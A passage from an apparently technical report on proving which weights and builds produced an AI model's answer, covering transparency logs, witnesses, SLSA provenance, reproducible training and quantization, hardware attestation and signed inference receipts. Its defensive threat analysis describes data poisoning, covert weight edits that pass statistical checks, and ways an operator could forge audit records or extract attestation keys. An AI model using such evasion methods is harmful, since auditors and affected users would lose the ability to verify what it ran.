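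Cloudflare runs public logs and a monitoring service for its customers, yet it missed unauthorized certificates for one of its own services. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) recounts that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for the address of Cloudflare's public name-lookup service without permission. Fina said they were for internal tests. All 12 were in public logs, the first dating from February 18, 2024. Cloudflare began to investigate 563 days later, on September 3, 2025, after outsiders had noticed the certificates and two reports to its own bug program had been mishandled.

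Cloudflare's monitor didn't raise alerts for certificates that name an IP address. The company had too many certificates to review the alerts by hand, and it hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains because they were too noisy. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. It called the detection lucky, since most DNS clients don't require logging and Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs. Logging has since become stricter. DigiCert (2026) announced that it would log all its public website certificates, including test certificates, from June 1, citing a Google Chrome policy.

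The example operator adds one production entry a week, so its job is easier than Cloudflare's. The harder part may be ensuring someone still responds to an alert in the third year, after 150 weeks without an incident.

### Simpler records

Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) argues that insiders and intruders can change an ordinary database, so users who rely on one have only moved their trust from the download to the database. This problem affects the design many operators would think of first, a database that holds every manifest with its signature and lets servers look up releases. Signing each row prevents false rows, but an administrator can still delete a genuine one without leaving a trace.

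A hash chain fixes the deletions. Each new digest covers the previous one, *cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(dᵢ))*, so a change to any entry alters every later digest. The weakness is the length of the proofs. To show that the first of a million entries is in the chain, the operator has to send the digests of all the later ones, about 32 MB. For one fleet that hardly matters, since ten years of weekly releases need only 17 kB. A hash chain would be good enough for the example operator's own records, and the main reason to prefer a tree is that witnesses and log software already work with trees. (Meta's log for its AI service, for instance, isn't a Merkle tree.)

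Neither structure prevents the log's keeper from rebuilding it with different entries. Digital Bazaar, in a specification for event logs, warns that whoever controls the only signing key might modify the sequence of events at any point. A respected outside company may be less tempted than the operator to alter the log, but its staff could make a mistake, be bribed or lose the key.

| Record | If someone changes an old entry | Proof that one of a million entries is present | Split view |
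|---|---|---|---|
| Database of signed rows | A deletion leaves no trace | None; the server has to believe the answer | Possible |
| Hash chain | Every later digest changes | Up to 32 MB | Possible |
| Merkle tree kept by one party | The root changes | 640 bytes | Possible |
| Merkle tree with witnesses | The root changes, and honest witnesses won't sign it | 640 bytes plus signatures | Needs dishonest witnesses |

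### Logging a secret model

An operator can log a model without revealing it. Nobody can recover 140 GB of weights from a digest, and guessing them isn't feasible because a guess would have to match every bit. Someone who later obtains a stolen copy can use the digest only to confirm that it is the week-30 release. The full manifest reveals more, including the model's name and number of files, so the operator should log only the manifest's digest.

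Short texts need more care because someone can guess them and check the guesses against the digest. Suppose the operator also logs the digest of its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model. A rival who suspects the prompt is one of a billion variations can hash them all and look for a match. At ten million guesses a second, this takes 100 seconds. Valsorda rejected plain hashes of email addresses for the same reason.

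The remedy is a salt, a random value that the operator hashes together with the text:

*entry = H(salt ‖ prompt)*

With a secret salt of 32 random bytes, the rival would also have to guess the salt, which is infeasible. When an auditor asks about the prompt, the operator provides the salt and the prompt, and the auditor recomputes the entry. The operator can't substitute a milder prompt, because it would have to find a second input with the same digest. The salt should have a fixed length, since otherwise the operator could pass off the prompt's first words as part of the salt. Each entry needs its own salt, because with a shared one, unchanged prompts would have identical entries, and revealing the salt for one entry would expose the others to guessing.

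The manifest's digest usually needs no salt because it covers 30 digests of secret weights, which nobody can guess. If the weights are public but the chat template is secret, the operator should add a random value to the manifest before signing it. Anyone who obtains the manifest can still test guesses against the template's own digest, so a secret template also needs a salt inside its file.

The operator also has to keep every original text and salt. Valsorda warns that an operator who has lost the original looks the same as one who refuses to reveal something malicious. The log should hold only digests and signatures, because nobody can remove an entry and free text might turn out to be private or illegal.

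### Where the practice comes from

After the break-in at DigiNotar, the company could revoke only the false certificates it knew about. The break-in led to Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates. An authority submits each certificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed promise to include it, and many browsers reject a certificate that lacks promises from at least two logs. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

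A single flipped bit can make the entries in one of these logs inconsistent with its signed root, as happened to a log called Yeti 2022 on June 30, 2021. agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) reports that a monitor downloaded the log's first 65,569,149 entries and computed a different root from the one the log had signed. The author traced the fault to entry 65,562,066, then tried every one-bit change to its digest and found that the lowest bit of the first byte had flipped before the log computed the root. The cause was probably a hardware fault or a cosmic ray.

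The operator couldn't repair the damage, because it had already signed the root and finding an entry that hashed to the damaged digest was infeasible. A corrected root for the same log size would have looked exactly like a split view. The log stopped accepting entries, and browsers planned to retire it. No website was affected, because browsers had required promises from several logs in case one failed.

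Ayer counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025 in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six cases, a log promised to include certificates and never did. Ayer advises returning nothing to the submitter until the log has signed and stored a state that contains the entry. Newer logs work this way, so servers check an inclusion proof instead of a promise. The Go programming language's download tool has for years checked such a proof for every module it fetches.

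Ayer blames another six failures on databases. In March 2025, DigiCert's Nessie 2025 log slowed down because it needed at least 20,000 disk operations a second and its disks could handle only 10,000. Accepted entries were still missing from the tree days later, and the log had to be retired. In *DigiCert working to address log issues*, Blevins (2025) explained on the company's behalf that alerts had gone off but nobody acted on them until March 31, probably because staff received too many, hadn't learned what they meant, and didn't know who was responsible.

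### Tiles

The newest logs store the tree as small static files called tiles, without a database. pkg.go.dev's *tiles* (2026) describes tiles of up to 256 digests. Each tile covers eight levels of the tree and never changes once it is stored. A full tile is 8 kB. To build an inclusion proof in a log of a million entries, a program downloads three tiles and picks out the 20 digests it needs. Any web server can host the files, and caches anywhere can hold copies. The example operator would take nearly five years to fill its first tile.

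Certificate logs moved to this design quickly. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) announced that Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, would shut down its older logs on February 28, 2026, and write only to tiled ones. In *Discussion*, DeBlasio (2025) reported that by November 2025 Chrome's team was increasingly comfortable dropping its requirement for at least one older-type log per certificate.

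Tiled logs can still lose files, as Cloudflare's Raio logs did in the summer of 2025. Valenta (2025), in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, traced the loss to a software change that let a log keep running after it had failed both to save its tiles and to reload its last good state. Cloudflare's monitor recorded the problem but sent no alert.

### Rekor v2

Sigstore's log of signatures, Rekor, got a tiled version in October 2025. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* lists several changes that matter to an operator:

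- Rekor v2 collects requests into batches, so a signer waits a few seconds for an answer. The answer contains the inclusion proof, which the operator should store with the release.
- Sigstore starts a new log periodically, with the year in its address, and freezes the old one. Signing software has to fetch the current address through TUF, since a fixed address will eventually stop working.
- Entries no longer come with a signed time. The signer gets one from a separate timestamp service.
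- The search index is gone. To find its own entries, an operator has to read the log.

Monitoring became faster for NVIDIA even though the new log has no index. The company wanted to detect signatures made in the name of its AICR software that no release had produced. According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, the old index couldn't search for that kind of identity, so the monitor had to read every entry, and it read about 50 times more slowly than the log grew. With tiles, it reads 256 entries at a time, roughly a hundred times as fast, and one program can keep up.

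NVIDIA had to choose the new version explicitly. Sigstore announced in *Rekor evolution* that the public service would keep the old one as its default "for the foreseeable future". The new version breaks some existing programs, and the move to post-quantum signatures will break them again, so Sigstore would rather disrupt its users only once.

Software support for witnessing is further along than the public witnesses themselves, which are still at an early stage. Sigstore promised witnessing "soon" when it released Rekor v2, and enabled it in version 2.0.1 on November 10, 2025. Transparency.dev lists development and staging witnesses run by Google's TrustFabric team, with a production witness still in preparation. *Certificate Transparency*, by the witness operator IPng, lists a testing witness, a staging witness and a production witness under construction. A fleet operator that needs dependable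 witnesses today should make agreements with particular organizations, such as its auditor or a university, and a witness's signature will protect only the servers that require it.

### Checking a proof offline

A server doesn't need to contact the log. The operator puts the entry's position, the inclusion proof, the signed state and the witnesses' signatures into the bundle with the release. Valsorda compares the result to a large signature, which a server checks against a large public key made up of the log's key, the witnesses' keys and the number required. The example server takes those keys from the root record or its own disk image, and then:

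1. It checks the log's signature on the state.
2. It checks the witnesses' signatures and counts how many different witnesses signed.
3. It rebuilds the entry from the manifest and signatures that it is about to use, and hashes it into a leaf.
4. It combines the leaf with the digests in the proof and compares the result with the signed root.

Vulnerabilities reported in 2026 affected two of these steps. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a fault in sigstore-go, the library that also ignored expired keys. When an operator required entries in several logs, the library counted entries instead of logs, so one compromised log could satisfy the requirement alone. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026) describes how Cosign, Sigstore's signing program, could accept a genuine log entry unrelated to the file being checked. Step 3 prevents this if the server builds the entry itself instead of taking it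 from the bundle.

The extra data is small. The log's signature and two witnesses' signatures take up about 7.3 kB with ML-DSA-44, which the witness protocol recommends for witnesses. That is more than ten times the 640 bytes of a proof for a log with a million entries.

An inclusion proof shows that a release is in the log but not that it is the latest, so servers still need the timestamp record and version numbers.

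### When the log is down

A log outage stops the operator from publishing a new release, but servers can keep loading the current one by checking it against its stored proof. They shouldn't accept an unlogged release during the outage, because a thief could then bypass the log by knocking it offline. For weekly releases, waiting a few hours is usually harmless. An operator that can't wait can keep a second log with a different provider and let servers accept a proof from either, as long as its monitor reads both.

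If the log is damaged beyond repair, as Yeti 2022 was, the root keyholders approve the key of a new log, and the operator records the current release there. The operator should freeze the old log and keep all its files, since the earlier entries and witnessed states are still evidence.

### A public log or a private one

A public log such as Rekor saves the operator the work of running one. Outsiders can see the entries, and an operator that shares the log with thousands of others can't easily have it rewritten. But the operator gives up some privacy. As Trail of Bits notes, an entry records details such as the signing workflow and the identity behind it, so rivals can see when the operator releases something. Signing with a bare key reveals less, but anyone who connects the key with the company can still count its releases.

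Operators can also run their own log, as Sigstore's *Rekor* describes. A log with 52 entries a year could be a folder of static files. Valsorda added a log, private labels and witnesses to a small web service in fewer than 500 lines of code. Getting the witnesses' signatures delayed each update by less than a second. A private log works as well as a public one against a stolen release key, because the operator is the one looking for entries it didn't make. The log's signing key should be in a different account from the release system, so that one break-in doesn't compromise both.

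A private log without witnesses offers very little protection against a misreporting operator, because the operator can rebuild the whole tree just before an audit. Outside witnesses prevent this without seeing the releases. They receive the log's name, size and root, and the digests in each consistency proof. Some of those digests may be the leaves of individual entries, so short entries need salts here too. The auditor then asks the operator for all the entries, recomputes the root and compares it with the witnessed root. If the witnessed state has 52 entries and the operator hands over 51, the roots won't match.

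The witnesses' dated signatures can also serve as the independent timestamps that an auditor needs for old releases.

A private log with two or three outside witnesses therefore seems the best choice for the example operator, which has secrets to keep and a single organization to watch for. A company that publishes its weights has less reason for privacy and gains more readers from a public log. Either log covers only what somebody entered. An operator that controls its servers can configure some of them to skip the check and load weights that were never logged. Detecting this requires evidence from the machines, such as hardware-signed statements of what they loaded.

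### A record made with MACs

A Merkle tree uses only a hash function, so an operator with a shared-secret scheme could build the same tree over its releases. The operator would put an HMAC tag on each entry and each state of the log, instead of the signatures used in the public-key design.

Inside the fleet, this would detect some tampering. The operator could also replace the tagging key with its hash after every entry, *kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)*, and destroy the old key. An intruder who broke in during week 30 could not alter the entries from weeks 1 to 29 undetected, because their keys would no longer exist on the machine. Checking the record later would require the first key, which someone would have to keep in a safe.

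Outsiders get almost nothing from a log that uses shared-secret tags, because they can't check the tags without a key that can also make them. Two conflicting log states with valid tags wouldn't prove that whoever runs the log had cheated, since anyone with the key might have made one of them. A public log would also have trouble keeping out junk. Certificate logs do this by checking that each submission leads back to a known authority, but a log can't check a tag without the operator's secret.

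Witnesses could partly fix this by signing the root of the MAC-based tree. The record would then prove that particular bytes existed in week 12 and that nobody had changed them since. It still wouldn't prove who had approved them, and outsiders could rely only on the witnesses' public-key signatures.

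## Proving which build produced which weights

A hospital complains that the example operator's model told a pharmacist at 14:07 on March 3 that a dangerous dose was safe. The operator replies that its approved weights would have produced a warning. An investigator must find out which weights produced the answer and which build they came from. A build is one run of the process that produces weights, including its code, data, settings and machines.

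The investigator needs evidence for three separate links:

- Build to weights: a particular run, with known code and data, produced these weights.
- Weights to release: the operator approved these weights under a particular release number.
- Release to server: the server that wrote the answer had that release loaded at 14:07.

A signed manifest covers only the link from weights to release. To cover the other two, the operator adds new entries to its log. The build system signs a record of every build. A status program collects the servers' minute-by-minute reports of which model they have loaded, and every hour it signs the root of a Merkle tree over them. The investigator finds four relevant entries, shown here with shortened digests:

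| Log entry | First witnessed | Signed with | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build 405 | February 19, 18:40 | The build system's key | Weights `4d8a`, made from code `7e1c`, data list `90af` and base model `2b66` |
| Production release 8 | February 22, 09:12 | Two release managers' keys | Manifest `c2f7` |
| Test release 9 | March 1, 09:05 | The test release key | Manifest `e630` |
| Status, 14:00 to 15:00 | March 3, 15:01 | The status program's key | Root `a81e` of 300,000 server reports |

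The investigator works backwards from the answer:

1. The operator's routing records show that server 3127 handled the hospital's request.
2. The operator hands over that server's report for 14:07, with an inclusion proof that ties it to root `a81e`. The report lists manifest `c2f7`.
3. That manifest belongs to release 8. Only the 50 test servers had release 9 on March 3, so an investigator who assumed that the newest release had answered would have examined the wrong weights.
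4. The operator hands over the manifest. The investigator combines the digests of its 30 weight files and gets `4d8a`, which matches Build 405.

Without any one of these links, an important question stays open:

| Missing link | What remains unproved |
|---|---|
| Build to weights | Which data and code shaped the model. The investigator has the exact weights but can't tell whether someone trained them on poisoned data |
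| Weights to release | Whether the approved weights are the ones the build produced. Someone could have altered them after Build 405 finished |
| Release to server | Which approved weights answered, or whether the server had loaded weights that nobody approved |

Even all four entries don't fully prove the case. The routing records are the operator's own. The servers authenticate their reports with MACs, and the operator holds every key, so it could have written a false report for server 3127. Because of the log, it would have had to invent that report by 15:01 on March 3, probably before it knew about the complaint. But an operator that secretly ran cheaper weights all month could have logged false reports every hour.

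Logging a build record proves that somebody made a claim by a certain time and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that the claim is true. If the build system recorded the wrong data list on February 19, the log will still contain that wrong list, unchanged.

### Provenance statements

A provenance statement is a signed record of a build's inputs, process and output digests. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a format for these records, which uses the same in-toto statement as the model manifest but with a different predicate. Google argued in 2023 that the format needed no special extension for models, because training is a kind of build and training data a kind of dependency. It conceded that describing datasets and pretrained models needed more work.

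The statement for Build 405, a weekly fine-tuning run that starts from an existing base model, might look like this in shortened form:

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto statement, version 1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "example-70b", "digest": { "sha256": "4d8a...17" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance, version 1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "fine-tuning job, version 3",
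      "externalParameters": {
        "recipe": "weekly.yaml",
        "data_list": "90af...c4"
      },
      "internalParameters": { "gpus": 16 },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "training code", "digest": { "gitCommit": "7e1c...b8" } },
        { "name": "base model",    "digest": { "sha256": "2b66...0d" } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder":  { "id": "production training cluster" },
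      "metadata": { "invocationId": "405",
                    "startedOn":  "February 19, 00:10",
                    "finishedOn": "February 19, 18:31" }
    }
  }
}
```

`subject` lists the build's outputs. `externalParameters` holds the parameters set by whoever requested the build. SLSA treats these as untrusted, so a checker has to compare them with expected values and should reject any it doesn't recognize. `internalParameters` holds the build system's own settings. `resolvedDependencies` lists the files the build fetched. `builder` identifies everything people have to trust to run the build and record it honestly, including the hardware and the staff. The base model has its own provenance statement, which the investigator can find using the digest `2b66`.

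The format requires only a "best effort" list of dependencies, even at SLSA's highest build level. This is a bigger weakness for models than for ordinary software, where a missing dependency may be a minor library. A model's dependencies include the training data and the base model, which matter most. The external parameters must be complete at the highest level, so the example operator passes the digest of its data list as one of them. It also cuts the training job off from all other data, so that the job can't read a poisoned file missing from the list.

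The levels differ mainly in who makes the statement and how well they protect the signing key. SLSA's *Build* track describes them as follows:

- At level 1, a provenance statement exists. It may be unsigned, and forging it is trivial.
- At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the statement.
- At level 3, the platform also keeps the signing key away from the build steps and prevents one run from influencing another.

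The build system should hold the signing key, because a developer with the key could train a model anywhere, on any data, and sign a statement that names the approved code. The training script runs on the build machine, and a developer could edit it to read the key, so the signing program has to run where the training code can't reach it. A checker also has to accept only particular pairs of signer and builder. Otherwise, someone could use the test cluster's key to sign a statement that names the production cluster as the builder.

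Long training runs make level 3 hard to reach. If an engineer logs in to a running job and changes a setting by hand, the change affects the weights but isn't recorded among the parameters. One solution is to treat each intervention as the start of a new build, with the latest checkpoint (a saved copy of the unfinished model) as its input. A run with 20 interventions would then have 21 linked statements.

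With a shared secret, the release program would need the build system's MAC key to check its statements, so an intruder in the release program could forge statements about builds that never happened.

Somebody also has to act on the statements. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate that every model must pass before it enters a trusted environment. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment, hyperparameters, hardware and run records. Release claims cover matters such as the file format, scan results and the permissions the model needs. The gate checks signatures and provenance, scans the files, then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records the decision. In their walkthrough, a downloaded checkpoint has no identified signer and uses a format that can run code when it loads, so the gate quarantines it until someone supplies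 the missing evidence or repackages the files.

The proposal is a four-page position paper with no measurements. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how much time the gate adds per model and how often it blocks harmless models. If the example operator ran the gate before its release managers sign, the link between weights and release would be stronger, because the managers would never receive weights without a valid build record.

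### Repeating the build

A build is reproducible if someone else can run it and get the same bytes, so nobody has to trust the machine that ran it first. Liu and Tsai note that more than 96 percent of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux distribution, come out identical when the project rebuilds them. Many of the differences in ordinary software come from time stamps and folder names, which developers can remove, while in model training they come from the arithmetic.

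Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits each long sum into parts and combines them later. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order depends on how the operator divides the work among GPUs, and sometimes on which part finishes first. Software may also choose a different routine for the same operation after timing several alternatives.

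According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs of the same configuration that differ only in these small effects can produce meaningfully different models. An honest second run may therefore produce weights with a completely different digest.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish determinism from reproducibility. A deterministic program gives the same bits every time on the same machine and set-up, while a reproducible one also does so on different hardware. Many training frameworks offer determinism, and some large developers use it. DeepSeek-V4's training software, for example, is deterministic from end to end. The resulting slowdown varies a lot. *DASH* (2026) found that deterministic mode can lower throughput by as much as 37.9 percent, and its own method sped up part of the calculation by up to 1.28 times. Rhyner and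 colleagues list an overhead of only 2 percent for NVIDIA's Megatron Core.

An outside auditor rarely has the operator's exact cluster and so needs training to be reproducible on other hardware. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn built this into the training of a model with 1.6 billion weights. Their software always adds numbers in the same order and rounds them the same way. It computes each random number from a seed and a position, so the random numbers don't depend on how many GPUs are used. It also fixes the order of the training data independently of the cluster. An auditor can then repeat a single training step on one ordinary computer, such as an Apple laptop, and compare the results bit for bit.

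Repeating the whole run on such a computer isn't feasible, so the plan is for many auditors to check different steps. This works well only if they check nearly every step. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents could compromise a model of any size. If a dishonest trainer fits those documents into five of 100,000 steps, auditors who repeat 1,000 randomly chosen steps have about a 5 percent chance of checking any of the five.

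This approach was also slow, taking 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary training according to Rhyner and colleagues. Their method, CertiSum, avoids fixing the order. It uses four-bit numbers, whose products have so few digits that a standard 24-bit sum usually needs no rounding, and an exact sum is the same in any order. The sums were exact for 99.2 percent of the matrix results they examined. CertiSum runs a quick check of whether a result is exact and recalculates it with a slower method if the check is inconclusive. In a test of 200 training steps, far fewer than a full training run, an AMD and an NVIDIA system produced identical states for a model of eight billion weights. CertiSum added 11.8 to 60.5 percent to the time of each step for larger inputs, and up to 77.3 percent for smaller ones.

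In the example fleet, an auditor could realistically repeat the fine-tuning but not the base model's training. Suppose the base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, and 4 × 10^14 operations per second on each GPU, that took about 4.4 million GPU-hours. No hospital or auditor will pay for that again, even if every bit would match. But if Build 405 fine-tuned the model on one billion tokens, it took about 290 GPU-hours. An auditor could repeat it with 5.2 to 6.8 times as many, or 1,500 to 2,000 GPU-hours, which is affordable in a serious dispute. But the operator has to use reproducible arithmetic from the start, because an auditor can't add it afterwards.

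An older approach, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), lets the auditor use different hardware from the trainer. The trainer supplies extra information that removes the effects of the hardware, and both sides round intermediate results so that tiny errors can't build up. *Hawkeye* (2026) addresses the same problem for an auditor who wants to repeat a GPU's work on an ordinary processor. Neither method accepts a result that is merely close.

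### Two hundred quantized models

Quantization should be much easier to repeat than training because it takes far less computation, and in llama.cpp it runs on an ordinary processor. Liu and Tsai tested whether outsiders can repeat it for popular models. In August 2026, they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, a public model hub. GGUF is the file format llama.cpp uses. Two of the repositories contained no GGUF weight file, which left 198.

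They looked for four things in each repository: the source weights, the version of the quantization program, any calibration file, and details of the build environment, such as the compiler and processor type. None of the 198 repositories recorded enough for an outsider to reproduce the file under these rules. The source weights and calibration data were obtainable for 148, but that count includes weights that the base model's maker published elsewhere. The count falls to 111 if the repository itself must contain the full-precision weights.

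Liu and Tsai acknowledge that the zero is partly a result of the format. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed that part of the check. The researchers also searched publishers' model descriptions. Nineteen named the llama.cpp release, but none named the compiler, the target processor or the relevant arithmetic setting. The result therefore measures what publishers disclose and doesn't show that the files are impossible to reproduce.

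To find out, Liu and Tsai tried eight files from four repositories by one unusually open publisher. With only the disclosed information, they reproduced one. Two missing settings explained most of the failures:

- The recipe gives the number format for each part of the model. A label such as Q4_K_M suggests four bits throughout, but this publisher kept some parts at higher precision. For one small model, none of the 23 published versions matched when Liu and Tsai used the label alone. All 23 matched once they supplied the recipe.
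- Floating-point contraction determines how the processor calculates *a × b + c*. It can round once at the end, or round after the multiplication and again after the addition.

With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on x86, the usual processor type in servers, and five matched on an ARM processor. The standard x86 build already used the right contraction setting, so on x86 only the recipe changed the result. The file that failed on both processors came from an older llama.cpp release, which adapted its code to the processor it was built on. Liu and Tsai tried six set-ups without finding the one the publisher had used.

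A rounding difference in the last digit can change many stored weights. The quantizer divides the weights into small blocks and stores each weight as a small whole number multiplied by a scale that the block shares. It tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, the processor's rounding can decide between them, and a different scale changes the numbers in the block. The compiler setting that made the outputs match in the earlier experiment turns contraction off. In the one model tested for quality, the setting's effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

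The calibration file, which records which weights matter most when the model processes sample text, was another obstacle. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text and weights, and none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was only about five parts in 100,000, but quantizing with the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (blocks of data). A publisher therefore has to supply the calibration file itself, along with its digest.

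### Why a signature on the quantized file isn't enough

A converter can validly sign a dishonest conversion, so the signature doesn't prove that the quantized file came from its claimed source.

Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a list of every input: the digest of the source weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the build environment, and other files such as the tokenizer and chat template. Anyone can then repeat the conversion. Independent rebuilders publish signed results in a transparency log, so most users can rely on those results without repeating the conversion themselves. In SLSA's terms, the conversion is another build with its own provenance statement. The example operator would add one log entry between Build 405 and release 8.

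Accepting files that are nearly right would be much less secure. Honest builds in different environments differ slightly, and a checker that allows for those differences also lets an attacker make small changes. Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could make about two million small, randomly placed changes to a model of 1.5 billion weights and stay within the allowed variation. Targeted changes are more dangerous. By editing the numbers for a single word, Liu and Tsai made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the edit. Sharif's draft standard relies partly on error limits for each layer of a quantized model, and such an edit could stay within them.

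Checking a random sample of a converted model's blocks can easily miss a small change. A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If an attacker changed 100 of them, a checker would have to examine about 810,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If an ordinary computer can do the conversion, repeating all of it is usually better.

A perfect match doesn't rule out a harmful file. Somebody may have prepared the full-precision model so that it misbehaves only after an honest quantization, or chosen the calibration text to cause harm, and in either case the rebuilders would reproduce the harmful file exactly. The study also covers only quantization on CPUs, mostly for one family of models, so it doesn't show how well methods that run on GPUs would do.

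### Attesting a build with hardware

The operator can't repeat the base model's training, but it can collect evidence while training runs. One way is to use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. The hardware can sign a statement about which software it loaded there.

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, use this to build a chain of records from data to finished model. For each stage, the system does the following:

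1. It hashes every input and checks it against known good digests in a transparency log.
2. It runs the stage inside a trusted execution environment, using an Intel technology called TDX in the prototype.
3. It watches the run and records the operations, settings and software.
4. It signs this record and the output's digest with a key generated inside the protected environment.
5. It includes the digests of the records for all the inputs, so that a checker can follow the chain back to the original data.

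The prototype stores these records in a modified version of Rekor, in a format first developed for tracing the origin of photographs and videos. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it on two fine-tuning jobs, one for the small language model BERT and one for a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8 percent longer, mainly because of writing the records. Storing earlier results cut verification time by up to half.

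Spoczynski and colleagues call these performance tests preliminary, and the jobs were far smaller than training a model with 70 billion weights. The prototype attests the CPU, but large models do most of their calculation on GPUs. The researchers expect newer GPUs with protected environments to close that gap. Until an operator includes those GPUs in the attestation, the hardware's signature covers the program that directs the training but not most of the arithmetic.

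A larger problem is that the example operator keeps its servers in its own buildings, where it could physically attack them. Atlas allows for a dishonest model developer but excludes physical attacks on the hardware. *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't* describes how researchers used a $1,000 device to extract attestation signing keys from Intel and AMD processors. An operator that did this could sign a false record for any build. Hardware attestation therefore protects better against a dishonest developer or contractor than against the operator, unless someone else controls the building.

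### Independent reviewers

An outside reviewer can supply some of what the hardware can't. Before training, the reviewer and the operator agree on the code and data list. During the run, the reviewer reads the job records, asks about manual changes and chooses a few steps for the operator to repeat. The repeat can use the same cluster, so ordinary determinism is enough. The reviewer then signs the digest of the provenance statement, and the operator logs that signature before any dispute arises.

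Reviewers can check only what they have access to. The operator could prepare a clean run for inspection and release weights from another one, so the reviewer has to hash the finished weights on a trusted computer. Reviewers also miss things, as two audits did with eMudhra's one-byte keys. But they can check whether the data list makes sense, which can't be determined from a matching digest or a processor's signature.

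Work on common standards for such reviews is at an early stage. Laurie, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability*, propose a format in which a company lists its security and privacy claims, together with the evidence for each. They define five levels of evidence:

1. The program is publicly available.
2. Outsiders can also run it.
3. The source code is public.
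4. Outsiders can also reproduce the program from its source.
5. Somebody has formally proved its security properties.

The whole system is rated at the level of its weakest part. That works for the software around a model, but an operator that keeps its weights secret couldn't reach even the lowest level for the weights themselves. Such operators need evidence that a few trusted people can check in private. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders can produce trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a model's weights.

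For Build 405, the three kinds of support compare like this:

| Method | What it adds to the build record | What could still be wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the build | The listed inputs produce exactly these weights | The inputs themselves may be harmful | 1,500 to 2,000 GPU-hours with reproducible arithmetic |
| Hardware attestation | A known program read these inputs and produced these weights | The operator may have extracted the hardware's key | Under 8 percent in Atlas's small tests |
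| Independent reviewer | An outsider checked the records and the data at the time | The operator may have hidden something, or the reviewer may have missed it | Mostly staff time |

The example operator could reasonably use a reviewer and hardware attestation for the base model, because nobody will repeat that run later. For the weekly builds, it could make the arithmetic reproducible and let the reviewer choose a few each year to repeat in full. The operator shouldn't know the selection in advance.

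### From the release to the answer

None of these methods shows what a particular server was running at a particular time. Several individual drafts submitted to the IETF try to extend the records to cover this. Sharif proposes a chain of five kinds of record, for the training data, weights, quantization, deployment and each answer. Each record after the first contains the digest of the one before it. The server signs the record for each answer, which contains the time and digests of the question, the answer and the weights.

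With such a signature, the hospital could prove that it hadn't edited the answer, and the operator couldn't later claim that release 9 had written it. But software on the server selects the weights to load and the digest to sign, so a dishonest operator could run one model and sign the digest of another. Proving which weights produced the answer takes evidence from the server's hardware.

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) links each answer's record to a hardware statement. The draft covers two kinds of protected environment, Intel's and Amazon's, but not GPUs. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) addresses whether the company whose name is on a model authorized the server that answered. Both are proposals by individuals, not IETF standards.

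Sharif's draft also has two practical problems for long disputes. It uses ECDSA with P-256, which is on the list of algorithms that NSA wants operators to search for. It also removes a retired key from the provider's public list after 30 days, and after that the key has to be found in the provider's archive. If the hospital complains in June, it may have to ask the operator for the public key needed to check the operator's signature. The operator should therefore record those public keys in its log as well.

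The same draft would record the training data as a Merkle tree with one leaf for each document. The operator can then prove that a particular document was in the collection without revealing the others. The tree doesn't prove that training used every document in the collection, or that it used only those documents.

An investigator still needs these records, because putting the hospital's question to the release-8 weights again wouldn't reliably show whether they produced the original answer. A different answer would prove little. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the same weights, software and question can give different answers on different GPUs, or when the server handles more requests at once. This can happen even when the model always picks its most likely next word. A matching answer wouldn't be conclusive either,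 since releases 8 and 9 may agree on most questions.

Operators can make answers repeatable, but doing so slows the system. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that one method gave identical output in 1,000 runs but reduced throughput by about 61.5 percent, and that later work cut the loss to about 34 percent. The example operator is unlikely to accept such a loss across its whole fleet. It could use the method only for medical questions, and store each question with the settings and random seed needed to repeat the answer.

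### Escrow with later disclosure

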